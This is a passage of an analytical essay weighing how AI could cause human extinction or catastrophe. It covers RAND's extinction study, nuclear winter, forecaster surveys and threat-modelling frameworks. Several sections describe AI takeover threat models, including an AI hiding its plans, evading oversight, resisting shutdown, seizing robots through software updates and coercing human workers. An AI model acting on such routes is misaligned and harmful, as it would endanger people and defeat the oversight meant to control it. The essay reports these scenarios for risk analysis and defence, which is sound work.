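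One convincing scenario would refute the hypothesis, but no number of failed scenarios would prove it. The overheating scenario came closest to refuting it, and the researchers called it a "potential falsification", according to The Sociable. They concluded that each kind of extinction would be immensely challenging to bring about and that none could happen by accident. In his article, Vermeer expresses a little more worry about pandemics than appears in the report, and calls them a plausible extinction threat.

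According to Vermeer, the study consisted of three people working through what an AI would have to do to kill everyone, though The Sociable describes it as a wargame. Their conclusions therefore depend on how well they judged the obstacles. Those conclusions are probably most reliable for nuclear war, where the weapons already exist, and least reliable where future technology could remove an obstacle.

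### Counting survivors

Vermeer points out that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive. With a world population of about 8.2 billion, the calculation is

$$8{,}200{,}000{,}000 \times (1 - 0.9999) = 820{,}000.$$

If each person had an independent 0.01% chance of surviving, the chance that nobody survived would be about $e^{-820{,}000}$, which is effectively zero. For everyone's death to be more likely than not, each person's independent chance of surviving would have to be below about one in 12 billion. In practice, extinction would need a cause that left people everywhere with almost no chance of surviving. The overheating scenario troubled RAND most, perhaps because an uninhabitable planet would have no safe places.

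The survivors' distribution would matter as well as their number. A city of a million people would have about 100 survivors, while a village of 500 would probably have none. Many survivors would be alone, perhaps grieving or injured, and would not know how to grow food. Communities the disease never reached would be much better off because they would still have their families, skills and tools. An untouched island of 3,000 people might do more for the species' survival than 3,000 people scattered across a continent.

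### Nuclear winter

RAND considered an extreme case in which an AI somehow launches all of the world's nuclear warheads, of which there are more than 12,000. Vermeer argues that the explosions couldn't hit everyone directly and that there are too few warheads to contaminate all the usable farmland. The fires would also produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs.

Far more people could die of hunger than in the explosions. Smoke from burning cities might rise into the upper atmosphere, above the rain that would normally wash it out, and block sunlight for years. This is known as nuclear winter. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites Xia and colleagues (2022), who estimated that more than two billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than five billion after one between the United States and Russia. But Reisner and colleagues (2019) predicted much less soot and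 milder effects.

Scientists disagree mostly about how much soot from a nuclear war would rise high enough to cool the climate. In *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, Ross (2025) writes that both sides expect substantial global cooling if a great deal of it does. Researchers at universities and civilian agencies have generally predicted severe effects, while those at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons have generally doubted them. Ross suspects that the weapons laboratories' interests have influenced their researchers' judgment, though he accepts that many of the uncertainties are real.

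The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) did not settle the dispute. The committee reviewed existing research but ran no models of its own, and it excluded radioactive fallout. It found that uncertainty accumulates at every step, from the choice of targets through the fires, smoke and climate effects to society's response. It also criticised earlier studies for assuming that countries would fire tens of thousands of warheads or use their whole arsenals. The largest of the four scenarios it suggested has 2,000 warheads. A United Nations panel is due to publish another assessment in 2027.

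None of these estimates comes close to extinction. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) cites estimates that 260 million to 5.3 billion people could lack enough food two years after a war, depending on the amount of soot and how people respond. Even the highest figure leaves well over two billion people with food. Some of the studies Ross describes predict cooling as great as in the coldest part of the last ice age, which people survived with stone tools. But those people were used to the cold and didn't depend on crops, so their survival is better evidence that some people would live than that most would.

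The survivors would be spread unevenly. *No Place to Hide?*, a review of how different regions would cope with global catastrophes, suggests that the Southern Hemisphere might fare better because most of the likely targets are in the Northern Hemisphere.

People could also make some food without farms, for example from edible microbes or by chemical synthesis. Richards (2025), in *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture*, calculates that feeding the whole US population this way would take about 16% of the country's annual natural gas production, 6% of its electricity and $530 billion worth of factories. The gas could last for more than five centuries. But if a disaster struck when food stocks were low, people might starve before the factories were ready, so Richards recommends building pilot plants and storing more crops in advance. The plan also requires working gas wells and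 power stations, which a country might not have after a nuclear war.

### How few people could recover?

Vermeer thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. Some evidence from past populations supports this. New Zealand's Māori population probably began with a few hundred settlers around the 13th century, and had grown to roughly 100,000 by the time James Cook arrived in 1769. In 2023 a group of geneticists estimated that humanity's ancestors had fallen to about 1,280 breeding individuals some 900,000 years ago and stayed near that number for more than 100,000 years, though other researchers dispute this.

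New Zealand's settlers were healthy, chose to go there, brought crops and knew how to live off the sea. A few thousand survivors of a pandemic might have none of these advantages. A small group can also die out through bad luck, such as a harsh winter or several years in which few girls are born. The minimum number of survivors needed therefore depends on who they are and whether they can find one another.

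Recovery could take a very long time. The table shows how long the population would take to return to 8.2 billion at two constant growth rates. Average growth in the ten thousand years before 1700 was below the lower of these rates.

| Share of people killed | Survivors | Years to recover at 1% a year | Years at 0.1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 820 million | 231 | 2,304 |
| 99% | 82 million | 463 | 4,607 |
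| 99.99% | 820,000 | 926 | 9,215 |
| 99.9999% | 8,200 | 1,388 | 13,822 |

Survivors would not need to restore the population to 8.2 billion to rebuild a civilisation, but a long recovery would leave more time for something else to go wrong. The RAND researchers warn that the risk of extinction could be high even if enough people survived, because the survivors would be much more vulnerable to the next disaster. ÓhÉigeartaigh gives the example of a world that, after a nuclear war, can no longer organise a mission to deflect an asteroid.

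Suppose, using an invented figure, that the survivors of a catastrophe that killed 99.99% of people had a one-in-10,000 chance of dying out each year. They would have about a 91% chance of surviving a recovery that took 926 years, but only about a 40% chance if it took 9,215 years. The real risk would presumably fall as the population grew, but the example shows how a collapse could end in extinction long after the original disaster. Stored seeds, tools and practical knowledge could therefore help to prevent extinction, even though they would not prevent the first catastrophe.

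### Four things an AI would need

The RAND team concluded that an AI would need four things to kill everyone, and would fail if it lacked any of them:

- the objective of causing human extinction
- control of the key physical systems, such as chemical factories or the means of launching weapons
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough
- the ability to keep working without people to support it

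Vermeer says it is plausible that somebody could create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

The most disputable requirement is that the AI have extinction as an explicit objective. RAND found this necessary in the three scenarios it studied, but these did not include Bostrom's, in which an AI covers the world with factories for some unrelated purpose. *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that an AI truly indifferent to people would destroy them, along with all other sentient life from Earth. If that is right, an AI could cause extinction without having it as a goal.

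Physical systems may become easier for an AI to take over. In a separate paper on robotics, RAND warns that a single software update could one day put millions of robots under a hostile AI's control. It adds that properly applying existing good practice for networked machines could reduce this danger.

The plan would probably become harder to hide as it grew, because more people would have a chance to notice it. But people can miss things that nobody is hiding, as the slow response to the Medicare breach showed.

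Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which found that today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control. According to Axios, AI would have to get much better at long-term planning, evading oversight, reaching real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Mills later reported that the leading companies' unreleased models had been difficult to contain in tests, so AI may be getting closer to these abilities. But a model that is hard to contain is still far from being able to run the world's factories.

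The four requirements aren't independent, so multiplying their probabilities together could greatly understate the risk. A very persuasive AI could get people to give it control of factories, and could then use the factories to make itself less dependent on people. If an AI had a 10% chance of meeting each requirement, its chance of meeting all four would be one in 10,000 if they were independent, but close to 10% if meeting one nearly always led to the others. The list is more useful for defence than for estimating the risk, since reliably denying an AI any one of the three abilities would, on RAND's analysis, be enough to prevent extinction.

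### Losing control with few deaths

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that campaigns on these risks, thinks RAND asked the wrong question. In its reply to the study, it argues that those who seize power seldom kill everyone in the territory they want, and instead show enough strength to make resistance look hopeless.

The Observatory's example is the German invasion of the Netherlands in 1940. The country surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, or about 0.01% of its population of 9 million. The Observatory concludes that an AI could take control with very few deaths and could then cause extinction later, by any means and at any speed.

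The example shows that we can't tell from the number of survivors whether people would remain in control, but the 0.01% figure makes conquest look easier than it was. The Germans bombed Rotterdam after several days of fighting, when they already had an army in the country, and they were threatening to bomb Utrecht as well. An AI would need some comparable way to threaten people. The loss of control was also temporary, because Allied armies ended the occupation in 1945. The Observatory could reply that if people lost control of the whole world, nobody outside would be left to rescue them. But taking over the whole world would also be much harder than taking over one small neighboring country.

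The Observatory also objects that an advanced AI could use methods other than nuclear weapons, pathogens and greenhouse gases. This would be a fair criticism if RAND claimed to have ruled out extinction, but its researchers don't claim that. The objection is much weaker as evidence that extinction is likely, because the Observatory doesn't describe another method that would work. It suggests that an AI could manipulate people through the media, or hire them with stolen money, but these are ways of gaining control or getting help.

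The two organisations mostly accept the same facts about people and weapons. They disagree about what an AI could do with power and whether people could recover from losing it. Such disagreements are common. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down arguments about AI risk made by guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk. Optimists and pessimists rarely disagreed about current facts. They mostly disagreed about forecasts and cause and effect, including whether people could recover from failures.

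Someone can also expect an AI takeover and still expect most of humanity to survive. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* assumes that misaligned AIs have seized effectively all power, then guesses that about half of the people alive would die on average, with about a 25% chance of extinction within 300 years. Of that extinction risk, roughly 15 percentage points come from industrial growth, 5 from the struggle for power, and 4 from AIs that actively want to kill people.

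The estimate isn't higher because keeping people alive would take very little from AIs with access to the resources of space. It would probably delay their expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources they could eventually use. An AI that cared about people even slightly might therefore spare them. It might not if it was extremely impatient, was racing other AIs, or never got round to acting on such a small concern.

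These numbers are guesses, and the essay describes itself as low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. One reader accepted the reasoning but thought there was at most a 10–15% chance that AIs would care even a little. The calculation gives almost no weight to what people would lose. Humanity could survive such a takeover in a small reserve, with no say over anything outside it, and this would still be an existential catastrophe.

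### Would an AI destroy its own support?

An AI that killed everyone today would soon stop running, because people operate the power stations and repair the data centres. The RAND researchers think this infrastructure would "almost certainly shut down" once enough people had died. An AI that wanted to keep running would therefore have a strong reason to keep people alive. One that didn't care about its own survival would have less reason to spare them, but it might stop working before it had killed everyone.

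This protection wouldn't deter people who used an AI to cause a disaster and didn't care what happened to the software. An AI might also misjudge how much it depended on people, and a failed attempt could still kill billions. Dependence on people also doesn't keep them in charge, since rulers have always depended on the people they rule. Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher at METR, writes in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence that AIs could plausibly take over the world and keep control of it while people still did essential physical work.

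Automation could eventually remove the protection altogether. Cotra uses the term "self-sufficient AI" for a population of AIs, with their machines, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. It would need robots to maintain the power supply, mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, make chips from the wafers and build new data centres. It would also have to repair the robots and find substitutes for any materials that ran out.

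No industry is close to running without people. Cotra observes that if people stopped farming tomorrow, the tractors would sit idle and output would fall to zero. In her terms, an industry reaches "adequacy" when machines can first produce anything without people, "parity" when losing the machines would do more damage than losing the people, and "supremacy" when removing the people would increase output, as it already does in chess.

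In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), Cotra and Lee disagree about when AIs could become self-sufficient. Cotra thinks it more likely than not that this will happen within ten years. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered self-driving cars and delivery robots, gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, with a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

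Lee doubts that robots will soon match the human body, which can work for decades and heals when injured. Robot hands are much clumsier than human ones, and a robot that goes back to the factory every week is no use at a remote mine. He also expects companies to automate 95–99% of a job with specialised machines and hire people for the rest, because people will usually be cheaper than humanoid robots. Those people would be spread around the world, doing tasks such as connecting cables and clearing jammed machines.

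Cotra thinks the software that controls robots is a bigger obstacle than their hardware. The recent tests on real two-armed robots suggest that AI is improving this software quickly, though the best model still failed more often than it succeeded. She also expects demand for AI chips to give companies a strong reason to automate chip factories.

Cotra's ten-year forecast is easier to believe if a few million robots would be enough than if it would take the 100 million or a billion that Lee talks about. Cotra says manufacturers now make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year. If they made 10,000 this year and doubled production every year, the total would pass five million after about nine years and 100 million after about 13. This calculation ignores robots wearing out, which is one of Lee's main concerns.

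Lee's other objection is that a superintelligence would lack tacit knowledge, as the novices in the biology trial did. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with all the machines and textbooks. Workers know which settings stop a particular machine from failing, and may never have written them down. Cotra replies that companies will train AIs on this knowledge because it is profitable, and that more capable AIs could work out the rest by trial and error. A superintelligence might also develop small self-copying machines based on biology, and so not need humanoid robots. Lee doesn't rule this out, but thinks it could take decades.

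People may not know when AIs become self-sufficient. Cotra expects a period in which robots do most of the work and nobody is sure whether the remaining people are still essential. Governments could get some warning by tracking how many people AI still depends on. Cotra guesses the number is now tens of millions, and wants somebody to map the whole supply chain to find out. If the number were 30 million and halved every year, it would fall to about 1,000 in 15 years, although Lee would expect the last few jobs to be the hardest to automate.

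AI could become much more dangerous well before it stopped needing human workers altogether. An AI that needed 30 million willing workers would need a large part of society to cooperate, and a strike could stop it. One that needed only 1,000 might manage with people it had coerced or who had chosen to side with it. Lee agrees that an AI could direct unskilled workers through cameras and earpieces, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it.

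## How likely do forecasters think these pathways are?

Cotra and Lee forecast when AI might stop depending on people, while other forecasters have estimated the chance of the catastrophes themselves. Only some of them have estimated the pathways separately, and their definitions of a catastrophe differ widely.

### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. In it, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts gave estimates, explained their reasoning and tried to persuade one another. Nobody can score a prediction about 2100 for decades, so on long-range questions the organisers rewarded participants who correctly predicted what the others would say.

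The table shows the superforecasters' median estimates for 2100, from a summary by Hadshar. Catastrophe was defined as more than 10% of people dying within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people being left.

| Cause | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% |
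| Any cause (a separate question) | 9.05% | 1% |

The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. The AI experts gave much higher estimates for AI, with medians of 12% for catastrophe and 3% for extinction.

The forecasters finished a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so these figures are now mainly of historical interest. In a follow-up survey, participants had to assume that by 2070 cheap AI could fully replace human labour or change the world just as profoundly. The superforecasters' median estimate for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. Some of the rise may come from the wording, because the follow-up question did not require AI to be the cause.

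Neither group is an obvious authority. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions with answers a year or two away. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that takes existential risk very seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. That comparison comes from the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The announcement itself reports that people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for biology and nuclear weapons. Each estimate may therefore partly reflect a person's general outlook as well as their view of that pathway.

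Some of the expert groups were also tiny. Bridget Williams, who wrote up the biological results with the institute, reports that only seven biology experts answered the final survey on pathogens. Their median forecast for extinction was 1.01%, about 80 times the superforecasters' figure.

### Epidemics with and without AI

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 study in which 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, and it rose to 1.5% when they assumed that AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

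The outcome is the same in both questions and only the AI changes, so the difference of 1.2 percentage points is a rough estimate of how much the more capable AI would add to the annual risk. If those annual risks lasted ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 3% without the more capable AI and 14% with it. But 100,000 deaths is far from extinction, and is only about one 8,000th of the tournament's threshold for a catastrophe.

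The experts also thought that safeguards would greatly reduce the risk. Their median forecast was 1.25% if AI had enabled half of non-experts to produce a living virus. It fell to 0.4% if, in addition, the best models stayed proprietary and had stronger safeguards, and the law required synthetic DNA companies to screen their customers and orders. The world of 2026 doesn't meet those conditions, since anyone can download models only months behind the best ones.

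Most participants expected AI to match the top virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. When Parry and colleagues later asked 77 forecasters about a similar outbreak in 2028, the median was again 0.3%, not 1.5%. These were different people, and their question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage, but the result suggests that forecasters may worry less about a test once a model has passed it.

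The forecasts also varied widely around that median. A quarter of the forecasters gave 0.005% or less, and another quarter gave 1% or more. Some forecasters answered again after learning that AI had made little difference to novices in the laboratory trial, and their median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said it would be 0.7% if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. All these figures include laboratory accidents as well as attacks.

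*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, uses past cases and expert opinion to model a narrower pathway, an epidemic started by a lone attacker. In the model, the annual chance of such an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI enables another 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a complex virus and also helps them plan an attack. Readers who doubt one of these assumptions can change it and see how the result changes, which they can't do with a survey answer.

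### A survey of 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years. The experts answered in three rounds, and between rounds they could read one another's anonymous reasoning and revise their estimates.

The experts estimated, on average, that if nobody took new precautions, there would be a 21.5% chance of a catastrophe from AI with dangerous capabilities and a 21.0% chance of one from people using AI for weapons and cyberattacks. Their average estimate for each was 12% if governments and companies took cost-effective measures.

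These numbers are far higher than the tournament's medians for AI by 2030, which were 0.01% for superforecasters and 0.35% for experts. Much of the gap probably comes from the definition of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues count a million deaths, $100 billion in financial losses, or less tangible damage on a similar scale, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide, as a catastrophe. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage. An expert could therefore give a high probability of catastrophe while expecting very few deaths.

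The categories are also too broad to separate all the pathways. Weapons and cyberattacks are in the same category, so one figure covers both a pandemic and an attack on a power grid. The figure for environmental harm stayed at 12% even with new measures, but the expert comment that Saeri and colleagues quote is about the energy and resources AI uses, not an AI deliberately overheating the planet.

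### How to count a pandemic that AI helped to cause

If somebody uses AI to start a pandemic, one forecaster might count it as a biological risk, another as an AI risk, and a third as both. In the 2022 tournament, several teams mentioned biological and nuclear weapons among the ways AI could cause a catastrophe, so their AI figures overlap with the figures for those weapons. An event can also fit none of the categories. The tournament had questions about biological attacks by states and by other groups, and Williams suggests that some experts may have been thinking of a pathogen released by an AI, which might fit neither category.

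An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely futures. In 30 of them, a catastrophic pandemic happens without AI playing any part. In another 20, somebody starts a catastrophic pandemic with AI's help. In 10 more, AI causes a catastrophe that doesn't involve disease. The true chance of a catastrophe is 60 in 1,000, or 6%.

| Where forecasters put the 20 AI-assisted pandemics | Biological risk | AI risk | Sum |
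|---|---|---|---|
| In both categories | 5% | 3% | 8% |
| Only in biology | 5% | 1% | 6% |
| Only in AI | 3% | 3% | 6% |
| In neither | 3% | 1% | 4% |

The sum can be a third too high or a third too low, even though everybody agrees about what might happen. The remedy for double counting is to subtract the overlap:

$$P(B \text{ or } A) = P(B) + P(A) - P(B \text{ and } A) = 5\% + 3\% - 2\% = 6\%.$$

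Forecasters rarely publish the last term, so readers usually can't make this correction. The same problem arises with a nuclear war that begins after an AI gives a leader bad advice.

Even a correct count doesn't show how much difference AI makes. If five of the 20 AI-assisted pandemics would have happened without AI, perfect safeguards on AI would prevent 25 catastrophes in the example, not 30. It therefore helps to ask about the same epidemic with and without AI, as the 2025 study did.

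Adding up the estimates in the survey of 24 risks gives misleading totals. The experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, and these add up to at least 180%, which is impossible for a probability. The chances for the five most severe risks add up to 90%, which would be the chance of at least one catastrophe only if no two could happen together. If the five were independent, the chance would be 63%, and if the other four happened only alongside the most likely one, it would be 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues warn that they did not estimate this combined probability. They also acknowledge that an AI helping someone make a biological weapon plausibly belongs in both of their top two categories.

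One solution is to choose categories that can't overlap. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, an essay addressed to a grant-making foundation, puts the chance of a catastrophe related to highly capable AI at 26%. It divides this into 9.1% from loss of control and 16.9% from other routes, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic that AI makes more likely. By these rough personal estimates, counting only loss of control would leave out almost two-thirds of the total risk.

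People can also seem to disagree because they count risks differently. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), almost all the AI leaders its reporters asked privately said their greatest worry was a deadly pathogen, which Axios called plausible but not likely. In the tournament, every group thought biology was less likely than AI or nuclear weapons to cause a catastrophe. The two results may be compatible, because the leaders were worried about a pathogen made with AI, which some tournament participants would have counted as an AI risk.

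### Headline probabilities

Public debate often reduces all of this to one number, "p(doom)". In September 2026, Axios listed some of the best-known estimates. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has said 99.99%, Elon Musk about 20%, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, between 10% and 25%. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher and sceptic, gives no number but considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

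Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, puts the chance at 10% to 20%. But he told CNN that such figures are gut feelings and that people who offer them are making "a wild guess".

More careful estimates also involve guesswork. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who in 2020 put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at about one in six, including one in ten from AI and one in 30 from engineered pandemics. Ord meant these only as order-of-magnitude estimates. ÓhÉigeartaigh also cites a survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something equally bad.

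Wording can matter even more than that. In a survey mentioned in the discussion under the tournament's announcement, members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when the question used odds, such as one in a million, than when it used percentages. An employee of the institute thought the effect would be smaller for people used to working with probabilities, but nobody had tested this on the tournament's participants.

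Axios points out that some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will take over, and a 25% chance that everyone will die if it does. That person could truthfully give a p(doom) of 5% if "doom" means extinction, or 20% if it includes loss of control. Two people who both say 20% might therefore disagree about how likely extinction is.

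An estimate without a pathway or an endpoint still shows roughly how worried someone is. If their estimate rises while their definition stays the same, they have become more worried. Such an estimate can also be a reason to act, since even a 1% chance of extinction would justify a lot of work to prevent it. But a government can't use it to decide whether to spend money on disease surveillance or on controlling AI, and nobody can add it to an estimate for pandemics without knowing whether it already includes them.

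### Where optimists and pessimists part

Comparing people's reasons tells us more than comparing their numbers. Koçak and colleagues studied episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast from April 2018 to March 2026. Two language models independently broke each guest's argument into a conclusion and its premises, and a third combined their answers. The models labelled every premise as a definition, a current fact, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, or a value judgment.

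The study covers several debates about AI. For existential risk, the models found 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions, then compared each optimistic one with each pessimistic one from a different speaker. The conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of these pairs. The models then looked for the "root" disagreements, those that did not follow from another disagreement.

| Type of premise | Share of premises in the arguments | Share of root disagreements |
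|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current fact | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value judgment | 16.6% | 11.1% |

LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both consider human extinction unacceptable and mostly agree about what AI can do now. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, which would give people time to develop countermeasures, such as a personal AI assistant that could block another AI's attempts at manipulation much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because complex software always has bugs and humanity would get no second chance. Their root disagreements are about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether well-behaved AIs could make a serious failure recoverable.

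Similar arguments appear in the wider debate. Pessimists most often argued that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals that leave no place for people, or that technology would advance faster than humans could oversee it. The most common optimistic argument was that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near future. Other optimists argued that AI would have no drive to harm people because it is a product of human design rather than evolution.

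The study has important limits. One podcast's guests don't represent everybody who has thought about AI, and the reasons people give in an interview may not be their real reasons. About three-quarters of the conclusions relied on at least one premise that the speaker never stated and the models had to infer. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of the 200 arguments they checked, but they were checking how the models extracted arguments, not how the models classified disagreements. The study also compares remarks made years apart, and a guest who saw no path to superintelligence in 2018 might say something different today.

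Koçak and colleagues note that an earlier project, in which opposing experts discussed AI risk for months, also traced the disagreement more to forecasts and causal beliefs than to values. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a project of this kind with 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI (*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*).

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of debate in the 2022 tournament barely changed either side's views, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments. Discussion alone doesn't seem to be enough to resolve disagreements about forecasts, but they should still be easier to resolve than disagreements about values, because evidence can show who was right. New evidence about how fast AI is improving comes out every month, but it is much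 harder to find out safely whether people could recover from losing control of a superintelligence.

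## How should a threat of this kind be described and assessed?

Analysts can describe the threat by hazard, by actor, by the AI's capabilities, or by the pathway from the AI to the harm. Forecasters sometimes disagree about an estimate only because they sort the same events into different categories. The categories also affect decisions, since a government that sees AI risk as a terrorism problem will buy different protection than one that sees it as a software problem.

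### One crisis, four descriptions

Suppose two nuclear powers are close to war when a satellite reports missile launches. An AI adviser tells one country's leader that the attack is probably real and offers four options, all of them strikes. The leader has ten minutes and chooses one. The alarm was false, but the other country retaliates.

An analyst who sorts threats by hazard would file this one under nuclear weapons, as RAND did in its study of extinction. That category covers every cause of nuclear war and draws attention to measures that help against all of them, such as having fewer warheads. But the entry would be the same if the leader had never consulted an AI, so it can't show whether AI makes war more likely.

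Military planners often start by asking who wants to do harm and who is able to. In this crisis nobody wanted a war. An analyst could check whether an enemy had tampered with the AI adviser or whether it had an aim of its own, and might recommend better security. If neither was true, the analyst would have no culprit to describe. Generous and colleagues point out that because defence planning concentrates on states and human groups, it also leaves out AIs that act for themselves, which might be impossible to deter or threaten.

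AI companies mostly start by assessing a model's capability because they can test that before release. They could measure how often the adviser mistakes a false alarm for an attack, and withhold it if the error rate is too high. But the danger also depends on how much people trust the model. If the leader believed it, even a mediocre adviser could cause this war. An excellent adviser could not prevent the war unless someone consulted it.

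A description by pathway traces one sequence of events, from the false alarm to the AI's assessment, the list of strikes, the leader's choice and the retaliation. This helps analysts identify a safeguard for each step. But an analyst who blocks that pathway may have overlooked many others, and people often find a detailed story more convincing even though each added detail makes it less likely.

| Description | What it covers in the crisis | What it leaves out | Safeguard it suggests |
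|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Two nuclear arsenals | The AI's part in the war | Fewer warheads |
| Actor | The leader, and anyone who tampered with the adviser | Harm that nobody intended | Security checks and deterrence |
| AI capability | How well the adviser judges alarms | Who trusts it and what they let it do | Testing before use |
| Pathway | Every step from alarm to retaliation | Routes nobody has thought of | A second assessment that doesn't use the same AI |

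A full description is best organized as a pathway, because a pathway covers the other three frameworks: who acts, what the AI must be able to do, and what hazard results. A list of hazards is still a useful check, since it includes dangers for which nobody has yet worked out a pathway.

### Six risks and seven dimensions

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) examines six risks: CBRN weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), cyberattacks, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental damage and geopolitical conflict. It describes each risk along seven dimensions. The table shows the values for three of them.

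| Dimension | Question | CBRN weapons | Sudden loss of control | Gradual loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Does anyone mean to do harm? | Yes | Variable | No |
| Competency | Does the harm come from the AI's abilities or its failures? | Abilities | Abilities | Variable |
| Entity | Who causes it? | Humans | AI | Variable |
| Polarity | Is one agent responsible, or several interacting? | One | One | Several |
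| Linearity | Is the chain of causes direct? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reach | Does the harm stay mainly among those involved? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Order | Is the harm a direct effect or a side effect of one? | Direct | Direct | Variable |

Knowing whether anyone intends harm and whether the causes are linear helps to identify suitable safeguards. Companies can check who their customers are to guard against deliberate harm, but investigating past incidents is more useful when the harm is unintended. When the causes are non-linear, a system can fail even if every part works as intended, so engineers have to study how the parts interact.

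Some of the values are debatable. Chin classes the harm from CBRN weapons as mainly limited to those involved, but a pandemic would kill people with no connection to the attacker. Chin also rates gradual loss of control as "variable" for competency and order in the discussion, but as "competent" and "first-order" in the paper's summary. Chin acknowledges that the choice of dimensions is subjective.

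Dimensions alone aren't enough because, as Chin notes, risks with similar dimensions can arise in very different ways. In the nuclear crisis, nobody intended harm, the AI failed, the chain of causes was direct, and most of the victims were bystanders. That fits Chin's profile for environmental damage, which is about carbon emissions from data centres, but cleaner electricity would reduce those emissions without preventing the war.

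Chin therefore also draws a pathway for each risk, from a hazard through an event to its consequences. In most of these pathways the hazard is the AI's capability, whereas other writers would call the pathogen or the warhead the hazard. Chin prefers the term "risk pathway modelling" to "threat modelling" because the word "threat" suggests that somebody is making one.

The pathways differ in where people can best intervene. For biological weapons, people can limit what design tools can do or prepare to contain an outbreak. In the example of sudden loss of control, a superintelligence makes biological weapons and drones, and humanity dies out. Nearly all the safeguards against this come before the superintelligence exists, mainly by stopping its development. Gradual loss of control, by contrast, begins with abilities that people want, so most of the safeguards have to come later, in how society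 adopts AI and whether people who lose their jobs can still afford to live.

Chin also compares each risk with a historical event. The event for sudden loss of control is the 1973 coup in Chile, when the armed forces ended 46 years of democratic rule. Chin accepts that people carried out the whole coup. This matters a great deal for a disembodied AI because, unlike the Chilean generals, it would first have to win over someone who commanded soldiers.

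The paper gives no probabilities, and each pathway is only one example of how a risk could unfold. It can help a government find places to intervene, but not decide which of the six risks deserves the most money.

### Evidence for every step

Sienicki and Sienicki also follow pathways, but they focus more on how well the evidence supports each part. Their "pathway-and-barrier" approach divides a pathway into steps, from the first failure to a permanent outcome. For each step, an analyst asks what could cause it and which barrier could stop it. The barriers include alignment, testing, limits on access, regulation, emergency intervention and, after a catastrophe, the ability to survive and recover. Not every barrier applies to every pathway, and misuse can bypass alignment.

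Evidence for one step does not count as evidence for the next. The table applies this rule to the nuclear crisis.

| Step | Evidence | Possible barrier |
|---|---|---|
| The AI recommends a strike | Models sometimes do so in simulations | Testing, and other sources of warning |
| The leader follows the advice | People tend to trust machines too much, but the simulations didn't test leaders | More time and a second opinion |
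| The other side retaliates and the war grows | Nuclear plans provide for retaliation, but no two countries have fought a nuclear war | Direct contact between leaders |
| Billions of people starve | Climate models that scientists dispute | Food stocks and food made without farms |
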